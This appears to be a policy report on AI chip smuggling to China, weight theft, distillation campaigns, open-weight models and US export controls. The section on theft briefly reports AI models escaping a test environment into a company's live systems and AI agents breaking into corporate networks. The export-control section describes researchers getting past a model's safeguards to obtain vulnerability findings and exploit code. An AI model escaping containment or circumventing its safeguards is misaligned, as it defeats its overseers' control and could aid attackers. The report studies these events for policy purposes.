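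Epoch's central estimate, published in April 2026, is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations, one based on allegations about chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other on sales inside China.

### The list of alleged diversions

Epoch AI collected smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025 from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The cases range from a student with six chips to the Supermicro servers, which Epoch counts as about 80,000 chips. The allegations total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

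Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of those H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so the two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the list.

The Megaspeed entry, about 50,000 processors that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites, has become harder to judge since April. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Nvidia did not say how many were there. Without Megaspeed, the list's total would fall to 171,000 H100-equivalents. The December 2026 indictment connects the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases, but it does not necessarily add any chips, because Epoch would already have counted those servers under Supermicro.

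### From allegations to a total

Some allegations are false, and some smuggling never comes to light. Epoch corrects for both, and the core of the calculation is simple:

chips smuggled = chips alleged × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch's middle values are 80 per cent for accuracy and 25 per cent for detection. That gives 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 900,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate depends heavily on the detection rate.

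| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. The middle values are almost the same, so the discrepancy matters only for the low end of Epoch's smuggling estimate. Epoch chose 25 per cent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, whose detection rates it puts at 25 and 33 per cent. It expects chip smugglers to be easier to detect than drug smugglers, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments.

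Dividing the whole list by one detection rate assumes that the hidden schemes resemble the known ones. If Supermicro and Megaspeed are a quarter of the large schemes, about six more of similar size should have been undiscovered as of April 2026. Six seems high, because an unknown company buying billions of dollars' worth of servers is easier to notice than a student with six chips. The detection rate for large schemes may well be higher than 25 per cent, which would make the total smaller.

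But new allegations keep appearing. Grunewald relays a report in The Information that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than Epoch's whole list, but the claim comes from two people who know her, and it is unclear how much the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

Epoch's result from the diversion data is a median of 530,000, well below the 900,000 in the simple calculation. Most of the difference arises because Epoch discounts the two largest cases separately. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Using the middle of each range cuts the list from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the same formula then gives about 610,000. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the shape of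 the ranges, because Epoch draws from them at random many times instead of multiplying the middle values.

### Counting dealers in China

Selling smuggled AI chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and The New York Times each found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch's second calculation multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. This method largely follows *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

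For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middles of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch also assumed that about 18 per cent of smuggled chips went to their users without a dealer, which raises the total to about 145,000. A few very large dealers would push it higher. Epoch allowed for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20, because the Financial Times had reported that a single dealer sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

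This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Epoch then averages random draws from both calculations, giving more weight to the diversion calculation, and gets 660,000. The result is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 because both calculations occasionally produce extremely high values, which pull up the averages.

Averaging also narrows the interval. That would be justified if the two calculations had unrelated errors, but five of the alleged cases are on both lists, and the Financial Times' dealers may also have been selling servers from the Supermicro scheme. Epoch's interval is therefore probably too narrow.

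### Three estimates with shared sources

In October 2023, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described smuggling as limited but likely to grow. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In CNAS's model, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them, while cloud companies set up as fronts buy in bulk and re-export part of what they buy. As a check, the researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

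*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds an estimate for 2025 to the CNAS figure. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 |

ChinaTalk treated each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as equal to an H100. But in CNAS's model about a third were older A100s, so Epoch's conversion gives only 103,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch's estimate for 2025 is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. ChinaTalk rates one of these, the B200, as equal to about 2.5 H100s.

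The three estimates agree quite well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrows CNAS's ranges for dealers. ChinaTalk and Epoch both use the Supermicro indictment and the same Financial Times investigation. All three depend on press interviews with Chinese dealers, who have a reason to exaggerate their stock to attract customers. A mistake in those sources would push all three estimates in the same direction. New cases can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro news.

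### Estimates from late 2026

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. This figure is hard to compare with the others because it measures the electricity the chips need. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to as many as 1.5 million chips. Grunewald says the Supermicro servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, which provides a way to check that conversion. If those servers held 80,000 chips, as Epoch counts, each chip needed at least 1.25 kilowatts, and 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.2 million chips. Epoch's median for the end of 2025 was about 466,000 chips. The SemiAnalysis figure covers most of another year, but smuggling would have had to grow very quickly in 2026 to explain the whole difference.

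SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this figure, and outsiders cannot easily check the full model. The firm has published some of the evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which compares trade records and finds that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's records and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

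Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is suspicious because ordinary servers cost far less. The analysts estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At Megaspeed's average import price of about $34,000 per processor, that would buy more than 300,000 chips. Some may have been legal H200s, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of those had reached mainland China by November, so they would account for little more than $1 billion of the trade.

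### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk gives the fullest breakdown of the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% | 560,000–1.1 million |
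| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 100% | 1.8–4.8 million |

The smuggled share here is half of the one-third that Epoch estimates, mostly because Epoch leaves out rented chips. The total is about an eighth of the world's supply. A colleague at ChinaTalk got nearly the same number in a separate estimate based on how much computing Chinese models seem to need.

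The row for Chinese chips probably includes computing power that was obtained in breach of American rules. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 in that row. If TSMC made as many dies for Huawei as officials told Gregory Allen it did, much of this computing power came from a Taiwanese factory in violation of those rules. Counting it as diversion would raise the diverted share well above 16 per cent.

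H100-equivalents also undervalue the legal imports. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has a large, fast memory, and ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100 at running a trained model. CNAS makes separate estimates for training and running models. In its median estimates, smuggled chips supplied 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 and 6 per cent of the capacity for running models.

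Renting chips abroad was the largest source and for a long time the easiest. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that in August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a forecast that rented capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The November rule on remote access makes that growth much less likely.

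The delay in sending data between China and a foreign data centre is probably a minor obstacle to Chinese companies training large models on rented chips, although ChinaTalk doubts they can do so because of it. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, and the delay adds only a fraction of a second to progress reports sent to engineers in China. China's own rules against sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

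### What buyers pay and what they get

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese company gets between half and two-thirds as many chips for its money as a legal buyer. In one reported order, a Chinese customer paid $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. The premium suggests that the controls made chips scarce, although it also compensates middlemen for their work and risk. However, a Financial Times article cited by CNAS reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

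*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* quotes Nvidia, which told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because the company services only authorised products. Chips fail, and a buyer who cannot return them needs spares and good technicians. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well engineers outside Nvidia can maintain its hardware. But the article also estimates that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of the chips in three months, so many customers evidently thought they were worth buying.

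There is little evidence of how the smuggled chips were used. According to Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, had acquired them from a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the documents are accurate, one of China's leading developers needed smuggled chips badly enough to get them this way, but they do not show which of its models used the chips.

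### How short of chips Chinese developers are

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Chinese developers' behaviour supports his claim, because they kept buying Nvidia's chips at a premium when Huawei's were legal and available. According to CNAS, of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose makers had disclosed the hardware, only two used Chinese chips for training.

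China is also far behind the United States in chip supply. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, expected the chips China owns in 2026 to amount to less than 5 per cent of the American total. Renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's supply by more than 60 per cent.

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary from late November, puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. The November rules cannot explain much of that increase, because developers had trained the models available that month before the rules took effect. Any such figure also depends on which tests and models one compares. Still, the lead is only months despite a roughly twentyfold difference in owned chips, so computing power is only part of the explanation. Chinese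 developers narrow the gap by renting chips, engineering efficiently and copying from American models.

If China's computing supply doubles every year, losing the smuggled chips would set it back by roughly three months using ChinaTalk's estimate that they made up 16 per cent of the supply, or about seven months using Epoch's estimate that they made up a third of the chips inside China. The real effect was probably smaller, because companies without smuggled chips would have rented more computing abroad or bought more chips from Huawei, though it could have been larger for a developer that depended on smuggled chips. Models would not necessarily be delayed by the same amount, since a developer with fewer chips can cancel less important work first.

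### Whether controls hold China back or push it forward

David Feith of the Hudson Institute argues that the controls are working. He says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, and that a Huawei chip released in 2026 still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. This supports the view that controls on chipmaking machines have held back Chinese factories. It is weaker evidence that the controls on chips work, because smuggled and rented chips come from Nvidia.

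The Cipher Brief makes the opposing argument that scarcity gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise lose to Nvidia, though it concedes that the controls "bought time". In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. His company, Nvidia, would profit from that policy, but he could still be right. The Chinese government has responded to the controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network for pooling computing power and a senior official who can steer research money to "bottleneck technologies".

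*Recursive Self-Denial*, a paper by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, projects that the United States will have about six times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027. If Washington stopped smuggling and unregulated renting and withdrew the H200 licences, the ratio would double to 12. Smuggling, renting and the licences together would therefore supply about half of Chinese companies' computing power that year. By 2030 the ratio depends mostly on how many chips China can make.

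| American computing power as a multiple of China's, 2030 | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| United States enforces strict controls | 17 | 5 |
| United States lets China rent through American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |

In each column, strict controls increase the American lead. But if the controls cause Chinese chipmaking to grow quickly, the right comparison is between strict controls with fast growth and looser controls with slow growth. Both give a ratio of five, so strict controls would not have increased the lead by 2030. The disagreement is therefore about how much of China's progress in chipmaking the controls cause.

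The evidence so far suggests that export controls are only part of the reason China is building its own chips. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the controls of October 2022. If TSMC made many of Huawei's dies, Huawei's rise owes less to Chinese factories. The Chinese government also restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them again in July 2025. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the American rule on H200s could permit sales of up to one million, about 25 times as many as Grunewald thinks have arrived. A government that limits purchases of legal American chips will probably keep supporting Huawei whether or not Washington relaxes its controls.

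## AI models: evidence on theft, copying and open release

The 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites would fill thousands of servers, whereas copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice and cannot recall the copy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and notes that chips and data centres are the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint.

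The file that holds a model's weights can be very large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per weight, the file would take about six hours to copy at one gigabit per second and about 26 days at ten megabits per second. An owner can therefore make theft slower and easier to notice by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

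Anyone who copies a model also needs chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them just to hold Kimi K3 at that size, and they could serve only a limited number of users at once. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely someone uses a copied model, but they are unlikely to stop a small team from running it. C4ADS traced more than 35 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutions alone.

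### Theft by insiders and intruders

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a foreign government or rival company stealing the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a company can fail to notice that its weights were copied, and one that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

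Less advanced models have leaked. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them. The application form was a kind of end-user certificate, and it failed because one recipient ignored it. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked an early version of a Mistral model.

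*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, is the best-known study of how thieves might take a model's weights. It describes 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. The researchers thought reaching the highest level would take years and need government help. The study is a good reason to think companies are vulnerable, but it does not show that any state has stolen weights.

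In the clearest court case, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, while he was involved with technology companies in China, he had copied more than a thousand Google files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that make thousands of them work together, not model weights. The verdict is strong evidence that an insider could take a great deal before anyone stopped him, but it doesn't show how well Google protected its weights.

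Knowledge of training methods may be easier to take than weights. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so knowing which ones succeeded at a leading company is valuable. An engineer can take that knowledge to a new job without copying any files.

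Two incidents at leading American developers became public in October 2026. In one, authorities arrested an engineer at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A hidden recorder would in any case be more useful for learning plans and methods than for copying model weights.

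The other incident was at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said no weights, source code or user conversations had been exposed. If so, Anthropic had kept its weights separate from its office systems. In both cases, the only public evidence that the weights were safe is the company's own statement.

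AI is also making break-ins cheaper to attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested models on a simulated attack against a company network. Over the 18 months to early 2026, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Secret weights should be much better defended than an ordinary company network, so these results don't show that an AI agent could steal them.

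### Training on another company's answers

Distillation is training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. These companies obtain a large collection of questions and answers, but not the model's weights.

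In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that their R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems.

Anthropic has published more detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused people linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. By September it had accused seven Chinese developers. The table uses figures relayed by AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven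 China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What the company allegedly wanted | When Anthropic gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding and use of software tools | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding and coordination of software tools | February 2026 |
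| Alibaba | 151 million in one operation | Step-by-step reasoning | September 2026 |

The February figures average nearly 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number, so a single account would not necessarily have looked suspicious. The companies allegedly used commercial proxy services, which pass on requests and hide who sent them, much as a front company hides the real buyer of machine tools. According to ClawBeat, Anthropic also accused some developers of sending their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and of buying records of conversations from resellers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that developers may be able to stop direct campaigns against their models fairly easily, but that purchases of other people's conversations are much harder to catch.

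Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its accusations gained official support on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models. The agencies may have relied partly on information from the American developers, so their advisory may not be independent confirmation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

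China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. It said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba did not respond when the newspaper asked about the June accusation. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said Anthropic was trying to protect a monopoly.

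The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Fortune (2026) also found the line between theft and standard practice unclear. But the defence does not address the alleged fake accounts and stolen credit cards. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the companies deceived a supplier to get something it had refused to sell them. Even so, they may not have broken export law, because the US government had long held that using software over the internet is not an export.

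### How much ability carries over

Early research suggested that training on a model's answers copied less of its ability than it seemed to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained fairly small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style, and improved little on tasks the training examples did not cover.

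In 2025, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model by training an existing model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.8 per cent for the much larger R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained mainly by trial and error solved 47 per cent.

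Several differences could explain why distillation worked so much better in the later experiment. The student model was already good at mathematics, and the test closely matched the examples it learned from. DeepSeek could also train the student on R1's full reasoning, whereas American companies usually hide most of their models' reasoning from customers. That would explain why the Alibaba operation allegedly targeted Claude's step-by-step reasoning.

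The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of what a company gained. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are the fewest in Anthropic's list, but that is almost a fifth of the number of examples that made such a difference to the 32-billion-weight model. A company might gain less from a hundred million casual questions.

These experiments also suggest that distillation is most useful to companies that are already strong. A developer with a good model and plenty of chips can pick up a missing skill from a competitor's answers, just as Iran learned from the centrifuges it bought because it had engineers working on the problem. A country without a good model or plenty of chips would gain less. The copier also has to wait until the competitor's model is available, so distillation alone tends to keep it behind, although its own later work may put it ahead.

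### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model spreads without a leak because its developer publishes the weights. In early December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Parekh's estimate of a nine-month American lead is only a rough guide to this gap, because it compares countries and some leading Chinese models are closed.

The lag varies by ability. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results.

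| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through 41 recent flaws in browser software | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it did once complete the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table overstates the help an ordinary customer would have got from them.

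Moonshot tried to reduce the danger in its next major release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement. A model that writes and understands software well probably learns much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary code, which would explain the small effect.

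Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Since then, anyone with enough chips has been able to train the model further, including on the material Moonshot left out. On 3 December, the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Open release limits what a government can achieve by guarding its own companies' models. If open models reach a given ability nine months after closed ones, perfect security at every American developer would keep that ability from other countries for about nine months. That may be long enough for defenders to repair a weakness in widely used software, but such security is much less useful for denying an ability permanently.

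American law also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes its own model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights and that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is the chips needed to train the next model. If the US government required a license to publish weights, it might have to defend the law in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the US Constitution protects weights as speech.

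### A control on weights that nobody enforced

The United States first tried to control the export of weights in January 2025, as part of the broader chip rule that it abandoned that May. The rule's abstract in the Federal Register says it covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The rule set the threshold at 10^26 training calculations, which only the very largest models might have reached at the time. It also covered some weights produced abroad, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

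The rule left out open-weight models, which was sensible because a licence cannot restrict access to a file that is already public. But a developer could therefore have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights, even though it might have needed permission to send them to a single foreign data centre.

According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the abandoned rule was still in the regulations a year later because the Commerce Department had told its staff not to enforce it but had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. In November 2026, the rule that restricted renting chips abroad also removed the entry for model weights from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster. Nobody enforced the control on weights, so its history provides no evidence of whether it would have worked.

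### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against a model for the first time. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company would need a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the order's arrival time as 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had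 no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

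Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. One of them was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If the tests were fair, the letter could not have denied China the ability described in Amazon's report, because a Chinese company already had it. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also supported its position in an open letter.

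The later tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, give some support to the government's broader worry. In July the strongest closed models could do things that Kimi K3 could not, so if Fable's safeguards had failed badly, a licence requirement might have kept useful capabilities from foreign attackers. Anthropic says nobody had found a general way around the safeguards.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Reuters described the blacklisting as retaliation. There is no public evidence that this dispute caused the June letter, but the dispute made the government's motives harder to judge.

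### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department treated the model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, which it had never done before, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It also treated a foreigner's use of the model over the internet as an export, even though Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already had that power.

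The letter was also unusually broad. It required a licence for every foreigner in the world, although the military intelligence provision it relied on concerns particular countries. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn them. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

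The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press observed that this did little to answer the deeper questions about using export controls in this way. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable returned the next day.

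By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious safeguard failures quickly. The letter therefore gave the government considerable influence over the company, even though the licence requirement lasted only 18 days.

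The US government got OpenAI to accept a similar restriction without a licence requirement. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step.

The June letter is good evidence that a government can cut off access to a closed model within hours if the developer holds the only copies of the weights. Inspectors could not have recalled Libya's centrifuge designs that quickly, and they could not recall a published model at all. But the letter was a very blunt way to keep a model from Chinese and Russian intelligence services, because it also cut off Americans and the businesses and governments of allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski advise other countries to protect themselves against another cutoff, partly by keeping open-weight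 models available. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a control meant to preserve an American advantage could send some of America's customers to its main competitor.

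## What governments changed after diversion was found, and what it achieved

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, while Iraqi scientists worked secretly on weapons in other buildings on the same site. Western companies had also sold Iraq much of its equipment lawfully, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list covered only items specially designed for nuclear use. Governments added a dual-use list to export controls in 1992 and reformed inspections in 1997 through an agreement called the Additional Protocol.

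### After Iraq: a longer list and wider inspections

The dual-use list covers goods such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals. Before approving a sale, a member government should consider whether the buyer might use the item in a weapons programme or pass it on. Because of the list, licensing officers had a reason to ask about goods they had previously let through, but the Khan network could answer with a false end-user certificate. Almost ten years after the list appeared, most of the equipment for Libya's machine shop came from or through Spain and Italy, both members of the group.

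Members tell one another about refusals, but Albright and Hinderstein pointed out in 2005 that members did not share approvals, and that the IAEA did not routinely hear about refusals. A front company could buy a lathe in one country, vacuum pumps in another and special steel in a third. Each purchase might look harmless, and if all three governments approved, none of them would learn about the other two purchases.

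The Additional Protocol supplements a state's ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state has to describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, with two hours' notice if they are already inspecting there and a day's notice otherwise. They can also take dust samples, which may reveal undeclared enrichment.

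More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. This is good evidence that the protocol can reveal hidden work, at least in a country that has decided to cooperate. North Korea has never accepted the protocol. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times as its dispute with Western governments worsened.

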